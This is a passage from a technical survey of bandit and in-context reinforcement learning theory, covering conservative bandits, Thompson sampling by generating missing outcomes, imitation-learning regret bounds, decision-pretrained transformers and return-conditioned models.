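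With K alternatives, regret over T rounds is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and the second is the price of caution. Halving α doubles the second term, but it hardly grows with time. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a cost of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case. A simpler approach, which takes the default until it has saved enough to cover all the possible losses of an ordinary bandit algorithm, is much worse. It multiplies the main term by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example.

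Caution adds less regret when the default is nearly optimal, because choosing the default then loses little reward. The algorithm does not need to know the default's mean reward, μ₀, in advance. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to rewards that depend linearly on features of the situation, and the regret added by caution there does not grow with time.

A policy can satisfy the constraint without learning, by always taking the default. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that the constraint alone allows regret of order αT. The algorithm keeps regret low by exploring, which it can do because the allowed loss grows with time. If the total loss relative to one fixed action must instead stay below a constant, worst-case regret against the other actions is linear. A fixed allowance permits only a limited number of trials, which may not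 be enough to recognise a better action.

One way around this is to use a baseline that already takes every action some of the time, like the news site that shows a few visitors a random article. Following it produces useful data about all the actions. According to *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), earlier work showed that a learner with such a baseline can keep its expected loss relative to the baseline constant and still have worst-case regret that grows only slightly faster than √T.

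### Limits that apply in every round

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) sets a stricter limit, requiring every round to earn at least (1 − α) of the baseline's reward, so a learner can't use gains from earlier rounds to offset a risky trial. In the example with A and B, this would bring the trap back. The learner could not take B until B's lower bound reached 0.45, but reaching it would require about 97 trials of B at an average reward of 0.6.

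A cautious policy can learn about actions it avoids if their rewards are related to those of the actions it takes. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) assumes that rewards are linear in an action's features, so an action close to the baseline has a similar reward. The algorithm takes the most promising action among those that are certainly good enough. If there are none, or if it has not explored enough, it takes a safe action with a random component that varies in every direction. These safe actions therefore provide information about the weights of all the features.

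Randomising between whole policies works similarly. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) studies sequential problems where the learner must satisfy cost constraints in every episode. Early on, the algorithm mixes an exploring policy with a baseline known to be safe, using pessimistic cost estimates to set the proportions. Pessimism here controls how much the learner explores instead of stopping it from exploring.

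*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a case where the usual safe choice provides no information. In each round, the learner shows a user two items, such as two responses from a language model, and sees only which one the user prefers. The obvious cautious choice is to show the baseline item against itself, but then the user's preference is random. A learner that did this whenever it was uncertain would get no data to reduce its uncertainty.

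The algorithm shows the baseline item next to the promising item that would be most informative. This counts as safe because the constraint considers only the better of the two items, though the other one the user sees may be poor. The added regret from caution does not grow with time, but the bound on it is proportional to 1/α², so halving α quadruples the bound.

The safety test from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* can also fail here. It needs a lower bound on the total reward, but comparisons reveal only differences between items. This bound may never become tight enough to allow exploration, and Deb and colleagues prove that regret can then be linear. They propose a test that uses only differences. In simulations, it kept the learner within the constraint in every round, while the same algorithms without the test violated the constraint early in nearly all settings. The test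 added some regret, though far less than always showing the baseline would have.

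## When does low prediction loss bound regret without a coverage condition?

The exploration rules in the previous section judge a rarely tried action mostly by how few trials it has had. A model trained on many past tasks can also learn how much a trial usually reveals. Under certain assumptions, the model's log loss on those tasks then bounds its regret on new ones, with no concentrability coefficient. This requires a loss that measures predictions of whole sequences of outcomes.

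### Two coins

Suppose a gambler wins 1 for every head and chooses between two coins in each round. One coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. A perfect model gives both coins a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, but its predictions for two tosses differ:

| | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25% | 50% | 25% |
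| One-sided coin | 50% | 0% | 50% |

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair of coins to distinguish a marginal prediction, of one outcome, from a joint prediction, of several outcomes together. Only the joint prediction shows that one toss reveals everything about the second coin and nothing about the fair coin.

The best plan is to toss the one-sided coin once and keep it if it lands on heads. Half the time, that toss earns 0.5 less than the fair coin would on average, so the total expected regret is 0.25, however long the game lasts. A gambler who never tries the one-sided coin has an expected regret of 0.25 in every round, or 250 over 1,000 rounds. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) extends the example to K actions, only one of which is a one-sided coin. A learner that uses only marginal predictions can't tell which action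 to try first, so it needs a number of rounds proportional to K to find the one-sided coin.

Summing log loss along a sequence can reveal the difference. Suppose a model treats every coin as fair. On the first toss of a one-sided coin, its log loss is log 2, the same as a perfect model's. On every later toss, the perfect model's loss is zero and the fair-coin model's is log 2 again. After ten tosses, the totals are 0.69 and 6.93. Next-outcome prediction is therefore enough, provided that the model conditions on earlier outcomes and the loss covers all tosses, not only the first.

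### Using a sequence model badly

A perfect sequence model can still lead to bad decisions. Cai and colleagues point out that several published methods sample one next outcome for each action and take the action with the highest sample. Suppose a learner already knows that two articles have click rates of 60% and 50%. The worse article gets the higher sample 20% of the time, and the two tie 50% of the time. If the learner breaks ties at random, it shows the worse article to 45% of readers and loses an average of 0.045 clicks per round, so its regret grows linearly.

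Averaging many independent samples of the next outcome removes both this noise and the exploration. The average approaches the model's predicted click rate, so the learner becomes greedy and has the problems described in the last section. Cai and colleagues ran both methods in simulation with the same trained model, and both did worse than the method below, which generates outcomes in sequence.

Osband and colleagues tested how much joint predictions matter for neural networks. They generated random classification problems with two input features and two classes, and trained seven standard methods on each. The methods' average excess log losses were almost identical for a single label, from 0.122 to 0.130, but ranged from 0.947 to 1.375 for ten labels predicted together. The clearest comparison is between two ensembles, groups of networks trained from different random starting points. Adding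 a fixed random function to each network in one ensemble left the single-label loss almost unchanged (0.128 and 0.129) but cut the ten-label loss from 1.356 to 1.015.

They then used the methods for Thompson sampling on bandits with 1,000 actions. Total regret after 50,000 rounds correlated strongly with the ten-label loss but not significantly with the single-label loss. The comparison covers only a few methods on artificial problems and omits the method with the lowest losses, which was too slow to run online.

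Wen and colleagues prove a matching theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. At every round, the model predicts τ future outcomes of all K actions jointly. Let η bound the expected KL divergence between the correct joint prediction, given everything the learner has seen, and the model's. A version of Thompson sampling based on these predictions then satisfies

regret per round ≤ √(K log K / (2T)) + K/√(2τ) + √(2η).

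The second term shrinks slowly. With ten actions, reducing it to 0.05 requires jointly predicting 20,000 outcomes per action. The algorithm also needs to know the prior. The more serious difficulty is that η refers to the histories the deployed learner produces, and Cai and colleagues note that a low validation loss does not appear to guarantee a small η.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Cai and colleagues avoid this condition by treating uncertainty as missing data. Imagine a table with a row for each action and a column for each round, where every entry is the outcome that the action would produce in that round. The learner sees one entry per column. After three readers, a site with two articles might have this table, where 1 is a click:

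| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 1 | ? | 0 | ? | ? |
| Article B | ? | 1 | ? | ? | ? |

If the site knew the whole table, it would show everyone the article with the higher row average. The algorithm therefore fills in the missing entries at random, one at a time. Suppose that, from A's headline and its outcomes so far (1 and 0), the model predicts a 50% chance of a click. The algorithm draws an outcome with that probability and gets 0. It adds this to A's history, and the model's next prediction falls to 40%. The algorithm finishes the row this way, then does the same for B. If the completed rows average 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, reader 4 gets article B. The algorithm then discards the invented entries, records the reader's real response and starts again. The model's weights never change, because it learns about the new articles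 only through the outcomes it conditions on.

Each generated outcome influences the later ones, so different completions end up with different averages. For a new article, this model's completed rows have averages that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After 60 clicks from 100 readers, about 95% of completions for a table of 1,000 readers average within 0.1 of 0.6. The noise in single clicks mostly averages out, so the spread mainly measures what the site still doesn't know about the article.

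With a perfect model, a completed table is a random draw from the correct distribution given the history, so taking the best action in that table is exact Thompson sampling. For the one-sided coin, every completed row is all heads or all tails, so the gambler tries the coin with probability 1/2 in each round until the first toss shows which side it lands on. The total expected regret is 0.5, which is twice that of the best plan but does not grow linearly with the number of rounds.

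### From offline loss to online regret

The model can be a network trained from scratch, a fine-tuned language model or even a prompted one. It can be wrong in any way, and its predictions may depend on the order of the outcomes even when the true ones do not. The assumptions concern the tasks:

- Each action's prior information (such as a headline) and its T outcomes are an independent draw from one distribution. One article's clicks therefore reveal nothing about another's.
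- The true outcomes of each action are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. This rules out articles that go stale.
- Rewards are between 0 and 1 and are a known function of the outcome, which the learner sees in full for the action it takes. (A shop that sells out does not.)
- New tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks on which the loss is measured.

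Let ε be the model's excess log loss for one action, summed over all T outcomes and averaged over this distribution. By the chain rule, ε is the KL divergence between the true distribution of a whole row and the model's, given the prior information. Rows are independent, so the divergence for the whole table of K rows is Kε.

A deployed policy uncovers the table in an order that depends on what it has already seen, but the order doesn't matter. The policy follows the same rule whether the outcomes come from the real world or from the model, so its choices add nothing to the divergence. By exchangeability, the fifth outcome it sees from an article has the same true distribution, given the first four, as the fifth outcome in a training sequence, so the offline loss already includes the model's error on it. Once the whole table is filled, the total divergence is exactly Kε for any policy.

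Now suppose the first t − 1 entries are real and the algorithm generates the rest. The chain rule splits the total divergence into a part for the real entries and a part for the others, and neither part can be negative. The second part is therefore at most the total, which gives Proposition 2 of Cai and colleagues:

average KL(true table given the history ‖ generated table given the history) ≤ Kε.

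This holds for a history produced by any policy, even one that collected its data very selectively. The paper's main text gives the two distributions in the opposite order, but the appendix proves the result for the order shown here. The order matters because this divergence is large when the model gives almost no probability to tables that occur, but can stay small when the model sometimes generates tables that never occur.

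Proposition 3 turns this into a statement about regret. A model that predicts outcomes can also serve as a simulator, in which the model generates the response to every action. Regret in one task depends only on the table, the prior information and the policy's own random choices. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 differs between two worlds by at most √(KL/2). For any policy, then,

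regret per round when deployed ≤ regret per round in the simulator + √(Kε/2).

Inside the simulator, the table-filling algorithm has a perfect model, so it is exact Thompson sampling and the standard bound applies. The result is Corollary 7:

regret per round ≤ √(K log K / (2T)) + √(Kε/2).

The argument compares the two worlds once, over the whole table, so errors do not multiply from round to round. The proof assumes that regret on a single table lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative, because a policy that switches between actions can by chance beat the best fixed action. Allowing for this could double the constant in the second term.

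### Ten actions and 1,000 rounds

With K = 10 and T = 1,000, the Thompson sampling term is about 0.107 per round. An ε of 0.01 adds a penalty of about 0.22, for a total of 0.33. Keeping the penalty to 0.05 requires an ε of 0.0005, which is an average excess loss of 0.0000005 per outcome.

| Excess loss over 1,000 outcomes | Penalty per round | Total bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.107 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.157 |
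| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.24 | No information |

The target is easier to reach than it looks, because excess loss doesn't have to grow with sequence length. A good model makes most of its errors on the first few outcomes, before it has seen much of the action. If the true model belongs to a family with two unknown parameters, fitting them to n complete past sequences leaves an ε of about 1/n by the usual large-sample approximation, so about 2,000 past actions would be enough for ε = 0.0005. A network that must also learn how headlines relate to clicks has much more to estimate, and no theorem gives the number of headlines it needs.

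Informative headlines can reduce the first term. Call an action plausible if its prior information leaves it a chance above 1/T of being the best. For Thompson sampling with a perfect model, Cai and colleagues prove that

regret per round ≤ (K − S)/T + √(S log K / (2T)),

where S is the average number of plausible actions. With 100 articles, 1,000 readers and S = 10, this is about 0.24, half the 0.48 that the general bound gives.

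### Where coverage went

The earlier bounds were large when some actions were rarely logged. No action is rare here, because the training data contain a complete sequence of T outcomes for every past action. A new policy uses at most T outcomes from each action's row, and the loss measures how well the model predicts all of them. Coverage affects the bound only through the factor K, which allows for a policy that draws on every row.

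Assuming that the data contain complete sequences is in effect a coverage condition. Most organisations don't have complete sequences, because they stop showing articles that do badly. Cai and colleagues suggest filling the gaps by resampling each action's recorded outcomes with replacement, but this can distort what the model learns. Suppose every article has a true click rate of 50% and the log has 20 readers for each. The recorded rates will vary across articles with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A model trained on long resampled sequences will learn that articles differ that much, and its loss on similar resampled sequences won't reveal the error. If editors also dropped articles after a bad start, the short records will be biased as well as noisy.

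The bound also requires new tasks to resemble old ones. A loss measured on last year's headlines cannot be used as ε in the bound if this year's news is different. Even if the distribution stays the same, the guarantee covers only the average regret over tasks.

### A penalty that does not fade

The penalty √(Kε/2) has no T in the denominator because more data do not always correct a wrong belief. Prior information helps the learner skip unpromising actions, but a learner that wrongly skips a good one can get stuck, just as a greedy policy can.

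Cai and colleagues give an example in which this loss persists. Each action is labeled "safe" or "risky" with equal probability. Safe actions succeed 50% of the time. Risky actions succeed either 75% or 25% of the time, with equal probability, but the model gives the 75% rate a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of rounds. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the learner has at most about a 1% chance of ever trying a risky action while a safe one is available. At least one of the ten has a 75% success rate about 94% of the time, so the learner loses about 0.24 per round on average. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the probability the model gives the 75% rate shrinks as T grows.

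The example shows that the penalty need not shrink with T, which is all Cai and colleagues claim. The example does not show that the formula is accurate for small errors. The excess loss here is about 3.1, and the formula gives a penalty of 3.9, far above the largest possible regret. If only one action in 1,000 were risky, ε would be about 0.006 and the formula would give 0.18, but the actual loss would be about 0.001 per round.

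The formula can also be far too pessimistic about mild errors. Suppose click rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the model's prior leans towards the middle, as if it had already seen one extra click and one extra non-click for every article. Over 1,000 outcomes, its excess loss is about 0.2, and the penalty for ten articles is about 1, which is uninformative. Yet this error hardly affects Thompson sampling, because the learner still tries every article and real outcomes soon outnumber the two imaginary ones. Log loss does not distinguish this mild error from one that stops exploration.

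*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2016), which Cai and colleagues cite, had already shown that total regret under a bad prior scales like √(T/ρ), where ρ is the prior probability of the true model. If ρ is 1/T, regret is of order T, a constant loss per round. Cai and colleagues also compare their result with that of Simchowitz and colleagues (2021), whose bound on the extra regret per round grows in proportion to T for a given total variation distance between the priors. The penalty in Cai and colleagues' bound does not depend on T, but it measures the error by KL divergence, which can be large when total variation is small.

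These results are compatible with the classical theorems in which Thompson sampling always recovers from a wrong prior, because those theorems fix the task and the prior as T grows, while the worst cases make the prior worse as T grows. In practice, a fixed prior can be just as bad. If the model in the example gave the 75% rate a fixed probability of one in a million, a learner with five risky actions would take 200,000 rounds on average to first try one.

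### Tests on simulated clicks and news headlines

In Cai and colleagues' first experiment, each action had two numerical features, and its click rate was drawn from a mixture of two distributions that depended on those features. They trained a small network on 2,500 past actions and tested it on 500 new tasks with ten actions each. The network's regret was nearly as low as that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. Methods whose prior had the wrong shape did worse.

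The second experiment used about 11,000 articles from a Microsoft news dataset. The network processed each headline with a small language model, and the researchers trained both together on about 9,100 of the articles. They simulated clicks from each article's recorded click rate, after shifting the rates to centre them on 50%, which speeds up learning. On the 2,280 held-out articles, the model's uncertainty intervals for the click rate contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from an ensemble of 50 networks did so far less often. Cai and colleagues suggest that the ensemble measures uncertainty about the average article with a given headline, while the learner needs a measure of how far the particular article might be from that average.

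The versions that used headlines had the lowest regret, but their advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignored headlines and past articles, was modest. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that headlines don't predict clicks well in this dataset. The method also takes a lot of compute. To save time, they generated 500 outcomes per action instead of completing the table, but this still requires 5,000 predictions for each decision among ten articles. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, but it performed about as well as the full version in a direct comparison on the news data.

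Both experiments satisfy the main assumptions by design, since training and test actions come from the same source and the training sequences are complete. They show that ordinary training can make ε small enough to be useful, but they don't test what happens when the tasks change.

### When each reader is different

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extend the method to contextual bandits, where the best article depends on the reader. The designer chooses a procedure for fitting a policy to a complete table, such as logistic regression or a set of decision trees. At each round, the algorithm generates the missing outcomes and the features of future readers, fits a policy to the completed table and takes that policy's action for the current reader. Regret compares the learner with the policy that the same procedure would fit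 to the real complete table. If the procedure includes a budget or a fairness rule, the comparison is with the best policy under that rule.

Three assumptions change. The readers' features must not depend on earlier outcomes, and the pairs of features and outcomes must be exchangeable. The actions' outcomes must be independent given the readers' features and the prior information. The algorithm must also know the distribution of readers, which a site can estimate from past visits without any record of clicks. The bound is

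regret per round ≤ √(KH/(2T)) + √(2Kε),

where ε is again the excess loss per action. The penalty is twice the one in Corollary 7, so an ε of 0.0005 with ten actions now costs 0.1 per round. The proof is different because knowing each reader's features breaks the exchangeability of the unseen outcomes. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the learner's choice probabilities with the correct ones in each round, a technique they adapt from Wen and colleagues.

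H is the entropy of the choices that the fitted policy would make for the T readers, given their features and the prior information, so it measures how uncertain those choices are before the task begins. For two actions, H is at most of order d log T, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the policies are. With two articles, 1,000 readers and policies that draw a linear boundary through five reader features, d is 6 and the first term is at most about 0.19. Without reader features, this bound would be about 0.03. Good prior information lowers H, which the worst-case figure doesn't take into account.

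Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 500 tasks of ten actions and 500 rounds, in one fully synthetic setting and one that used real news headlines. In the headline setting, a formula generated the clicks from simulated reader features and from sentiment and formality scores that existing classifiers gave each headline. In both settings, the method had clearly lower regret than greedy and partly random policies based on the same trained model. It also beat two standard methods that assume rewards are linear in the reader's features and learn nothing from past tasks. The algorithm knew the features of all 500 readers from the start, which a real site would not.

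They also checked the link between loss and regret by training the model on news data sets of different sizes. Models trained on fewer past actions tended to have higher loss on held-out sequences, and regret tended to rise with that loss. This matches the relationship the theorem suggests, in a setting where the past and future tasks come from the same simulator.

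## What if the model is trained to predict good actions instead of outcomes?

The table-filling method in the last section makes thousands of outcome predictions for each decision. A model that predicts the action makes only one, and an organisation can train it on records of a good decision-maker without logging any rewards. Such a model will still be slightly wrong, and the effect on performance depends on what happens after its first mistake.

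### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning in which the model predicts the expert's action from the state. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learned policy disagrees with it in a fraction ε of the states in held-out expert runs. Each run has H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1.

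Until its first mistake, the copy visits the same states as the expert would. An expert run contains Hε states on average where the copy disagrees, so the chance that the copy makes any mistake is at most Hε. After a mistake, it may reach states that no expert run contains, where its training tells it nothing. It then loses at most H, so

regret against the expert ≤ H²ε.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the loss grows at most quadratically with the number of steps, and some problems reach that rate. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each step on the pavement and nothing once it has left. If the trained model leaves the pavement with probability 0.001 at each step, it loses almost 5 on average over 100 steps, as in the example of the machine that could break down. If each mistake lost only the reward for its own step, the average loss would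 be 0.1.

Errors can also build up without a disaster. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence predictor that errs with probability ε when it sees the correct previous item. If ε is 0.001, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items when the predictor relies on its own previous output, compared with 0.1 when it sees the correct one.

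### Asking the expert for corrections

The proposed remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It trains a first policy on expert runs and then lets that policy act. The expert labels every state the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to the data, retrains on the full dataset and repeats the process.

Let ε now be the copy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

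regret against the expert ≤ uHε.

The proof compares policies that follow the copy for some number of steps and the expert after that. Moving the switch one step later changes a single decision, which adds at most u to the regret, and only when the copy gets that decision wrong. If the expert can always steer the robot back with at most 2 added regret, an ε of 0.001 over 100 steps adds at most 0.2 in total. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as H, and the bound is then εH², which is no improvement.

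This approach requires an expert to be available during training, and the policy makes its early mistakes in the real environment or a simulator. A held-out score on expert runs doesn't measure this ε, because it covers only the states the expert visits.

### Counting mistakes by the run

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that log loss on expert runs alone can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. With an expert that never varies, a perfect copy has a log loss of zero, so the measured loss is already the excess loss. Let κ be this loss, summed over a whole run and averaged over expert runs. The copy matches the expert for an entire run with probability at least e^(−κ). Regret is at most the chance of a mismatch somewhere in the run times B, the largest possible total reward, so

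regret against the expert ≤ B × (1 − e^(−κ)) ≤ Bκ.

A κ of 0.01 therefore adds at most 1% of B to the regret, however long the run is. Over 100 steps, this κ corresponds to an average log loss of 0.0001 per action.

Their main theorem gives the number of expert runs that achieves this. If the learner picks the policy with the lowest log loss on n runs, from a finite class Π that contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ

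regret against the expert ≤ 8B × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, about 14,000 runs limit the loss to 1% of B at any horizon. The older analysis bounds the error per step, so it must allow for a separate mistake at each of the H steps. Log loss directly bounds the chance of making any mistake during the run, which removes one factor of H.

The result has limits:

- If the policy uses a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with H, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can help again.
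- If the expert's choices are random, regret falls only like 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of runs needed grows with H² when rewards come at every step.
- If no policy in the class matches the expert, a small misfit at each step can again cost an amount that grows with the horizon.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster, Block and Misra rescaled rewards to keep the expert's total constant, and the copy's regret stayed roughly flat as the horizon grew. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, regret rose with sequence length, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. The copies had the same network architecture as the experts, so the policy class contained the expert.

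All of these bounds compare the copy with the expert. A faithful copy of a poor decision-maker is a poor decision-maker.

### Predicting the best action from a history

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is trained to predict the best action, which is a more ambitious target. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train it on many tasks whose best actions they know, for instance because they generated the tasks. Each training example contains a history of actions and rewards from one task, a current state, and the best action for that state. The model outputs a probability for each action, and training minimises log loss. After deployment, its weights stay fixed. It samples an action from these probabilities, adds the result to the history and predicts again.

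A model trained to predict the best action performs Thompson sampling if it samples its actions from its predictions. Suppose action B was best in 30% of the training tasks that produced a certain history. The prediction with the lowest log loss then gives B a probability of 30%, which is the probability that B is best given the history. A model that samples from this prediction therefore takes each action with the probability that it is best, although it was not trained to explore.

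The theorem assumes the model fits the training distribution exactly, for every history. New tasks must also resemble the training tasks. If some tasks are up to C times as common after deployment as in training, the regret bound grows by a factor of C. For problems with several steps, the theorem covers a version of DPT that also takes the current episode's earlier states and actions as input.

Each action in a history must also be chosen without hidden knowledge of the task, though it may depend on what had happened so far. If someone who knew the answer chose half of the actions, the most frequent action would usually be the best, and the model would learn to treat an action's frequency as evidence that it is good. Online, the model would then treat its own early choices as evidence for repeating them. When Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a model on histories with this bias and gave it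 fixed logs, it behaved much like the pessimistic rule.

In their bandit tests, with five actions and 500 rounds, DPT's regret matched that of Thompson sampling and UCB. They also tested it in Dark Room, a ten-by-ten grid with a hidden goal, using goals absent from training. Given logs of random movement that had earned an average of 1.1, DPT earned an average of 61.5. Labels from another learning algorithm worked almost as well as optimal ones.

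### Do trained models sample from the posterior?

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du et al., 2026) tested the claim on trained models, using two properties that any exact Thompson sampler must have. First, its choice probabilities in a simple bandit depend only on each action's number of trials and total reward, so reordering the history doesn't change them. Second, if the model simulates its own future actions and rewards, its average future probability of choosing each action must equal its current probability.

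DPT failed every test of the first property across three kinds of bandit. The second property requires a model that also predicts rewards, so the researchers built two variants of DPT, and both failed nearly every test. Yet one variant's regret closely matched that of Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards.

These failures do not show how large the errors are, because each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect tiny differences. One test also sorted the rewards in ascending order, which almost never happens in real histories. One variant learned to predict the reward of the best action, which is higher on average than the reward of an action that only might be best, so even a perfectly trained version would fail the second test. The other variant predicted the next logged action and reward, so its failures are better evidence that the equivalence theorem alone cannot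 explain why trained models perform well.

### When another algorithm produced the histories

Almost any logging algorithm would work with unlimited data, but with a finite number of histories the choice matters, because the model learns little about histories that the log rarely contains. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) measures the mismatch between the expert and logging algorithms with a distribution ratio, R. In each round of a history, the expert's probability of the action taken is divided by the logging algorithm's probability. R is the product of these ratios over all rounds, averaged over the histories that the expert would produce. For DPT, the expert algorithm is Thompson sampling.

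For linear bandits with d features, trained on n histories of T rounds, they prove that Bayesian regret is at most of order

d√T + √R × T² × √(log N / n),

up to logarithmic factors, where N measures the size of the model class. The first term is the regret of Thompson sampling and the second is the price of imperfect imitation. If R is 10,000, the log must contain 10,000 times as many histories as if R were 1.

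R can grow quickly with the number of rounds. Suppose there are two actions and the expert algorithm takes A with probability 0.9 in every round. If A appears in the log half the time, each round multiplies R by 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64.

| How the log chooses A | R after 10 rounds | R after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| With probability 0.8 | 1.8 | 429 |
| With probability 0.5 | 141 | 3 × 10²¹ |
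| With a probability drawn evenly from 0 to 1 for each history | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The last row shows a simple remedy, which is to vary the log's action frequencies enough between histories that some histories look like the expert's. The log as a whole then doesn't need to resemble the expert. Lee, Xie and colleagues similarly drew random action frequencies for each training history, which may be one reason their models worked over 500 rounds.

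Outcome-sequence models avoid this ratio because they learn to predict each action's outcome, then choose an action by a fixed rule. An action predictor must also learn the rule, and it trains only on logged histories. Using the logged actions as labels makes R equal to 1, but the model then imitates the logging algorithm and inherits its regret.

### Asking for a high return

A return-conditioned model, such as the Decision Transformer, needs neither an expert nor best-action labels. It learns which actions the log contains for each state and total reward. After deployment, the user requests a high total and the model produces the actions that accompanied such totals in the log.

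A model trained to predict which action led to a given reward can choose badly even when its predictions are exactly right, because a high reward can come from luck rather than a good action. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.9, while B gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the log contains both equally often. Every logged reward of 1 came from B, so the model always takes B when conditioned on a reward of 1. Its average reward is then 0.1, compared with 0.9 for A.

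Requesting a return of 0.9 would solve this problem, but *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where no request works. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, action B does so with probability 0.1, and A is taken in only 10% of the log. For each action, records with a reward of 1 make up 9% of the log. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for always taking A.

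They prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy if outcomes are almost deterministic, the user requests the right total, and the log contains that total often enough. The last condition can be hard to meet even without randomness in the environment. In one of their examples, good runs are so rare that the number of logged runs needed grows like 10^(H/2) for runs of H steps, or ten billion for 20 steps. The method also generally can't join the first half of one run to the second half of another, as value-based methods can. It did well in their tests on a small set of skilled human demonstrations, where value-based methods were unstable.

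### What each model needs

| Model | What it predicts | What its training data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's action in a state | Runs by a good expert, without rewards |
| DPT | The best action, given a history | Many tasks with known best actions, and varied histories |
| Return-conditioned | The action, given a state and a total reward | Runs that achieved the requested total through good choices |
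| Outcome-sequence | The next outcome, given earlier ones | Complete outcome sequences for many past actions |

Few organisations can label thousands of past tasks with the best action, so much of the work since 2025 concerns in-context reinforcement learning (the general name for methods like DPT) from logs that may contain poor actions. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that still train the model to predict actions, but give more weight to logged actions with higher rewards or correct for the logging policy's preferences.

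### Weak and partly random logs

A log can be weak because its actions earn little or because it lacks good actions, and recent experiments mostly test the first case. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) builds its navigation logs by taking the optimal action with some probability at each step and a random one otherwise. The average reward is below 30% of the optimal, but the mixture ensures that the logs cover optimal actions. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) replaces rewards with preferences between pairs of actions, one random and one from a similar mixture. In the navigation task, the preference labels come from the true value of each action, so the feedback is very good even though the actions are weak. Mixing in optimal actions also reveals hidden information about the task, which violates an assumption of DPT's theorem.

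*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) drops action labels and trains a transformer to predict values. Each training target is the logged reward plus the model's highest predicted value at the next step, as in fitted Q-iteration, but the state includes the whole history. The value of trying an action therefore includes what the learner could later do with the result, so a learner that acts greedily on correct values can still explore.

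The researchers trained the value model on 100,000 histories of a ten-action linear bandit, each 200 rounds long. It had lower regret than a supervised model on both random logs and logs from a good bandit algorithm. But the supervised model copied the logged actions, so the comparison doesn't show an advantage over DPT with optimal labels. With random logs from Dark Room, the value model earned an average of 14.5. It earned 9.3 when the researchers replaced its predicted future values with the logged totals, and 0.4 when they removed the history.

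The theory for this method still depends on coverage. The main error term grows with √L, where L is one divided by the smallest probability of any history and action that the log can contain. If the logged actions were chosen at random from two options, any sequence of 20 actions has probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so L is at least a million and √L at least 1,000. The method works in experiments with 200 rounds, where this bound is too large to be informative, so the network must be generalising between similar histories in a way the theory does not cover.

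Training on values also brings back the selection effect. In a bandit test with some actions missing from the logs, the model still overestimated those actions. Changing how the labels combine predicted values led to fewer harmful choices, but adding a standard pessimistic penalty did not reliably improve results further.

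## Can the guarantee survive when actions hide part of the outcome?

The regret bound for the table-filling method of Cai and colleagues needs no concentrability coefficient, but it assumes that the learner sees the full outcome of every action it takes. A shop that sells out doesn't see how much more it could have sold. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the method to this setting, the repeated newsvendor problem, and prove a similar bound, but under assumptions that are hard to satisfy together.

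In the model, each task is one product with its own demand distribution. Daily demand is independent and lies between 0 and a known maximum B. After each day, the shop sees its sales and whether demand exceeded the order.

### Scoring a forecast against sales

Suppose the shop orders x, and the model predicts demand with density f and cumulative distribution function F. If stock is left over, sales s equal demand and the log loss is −log f(s). If the shop runs out, it knows only that demand was above x, so the loss is −log(1 − F(x)).

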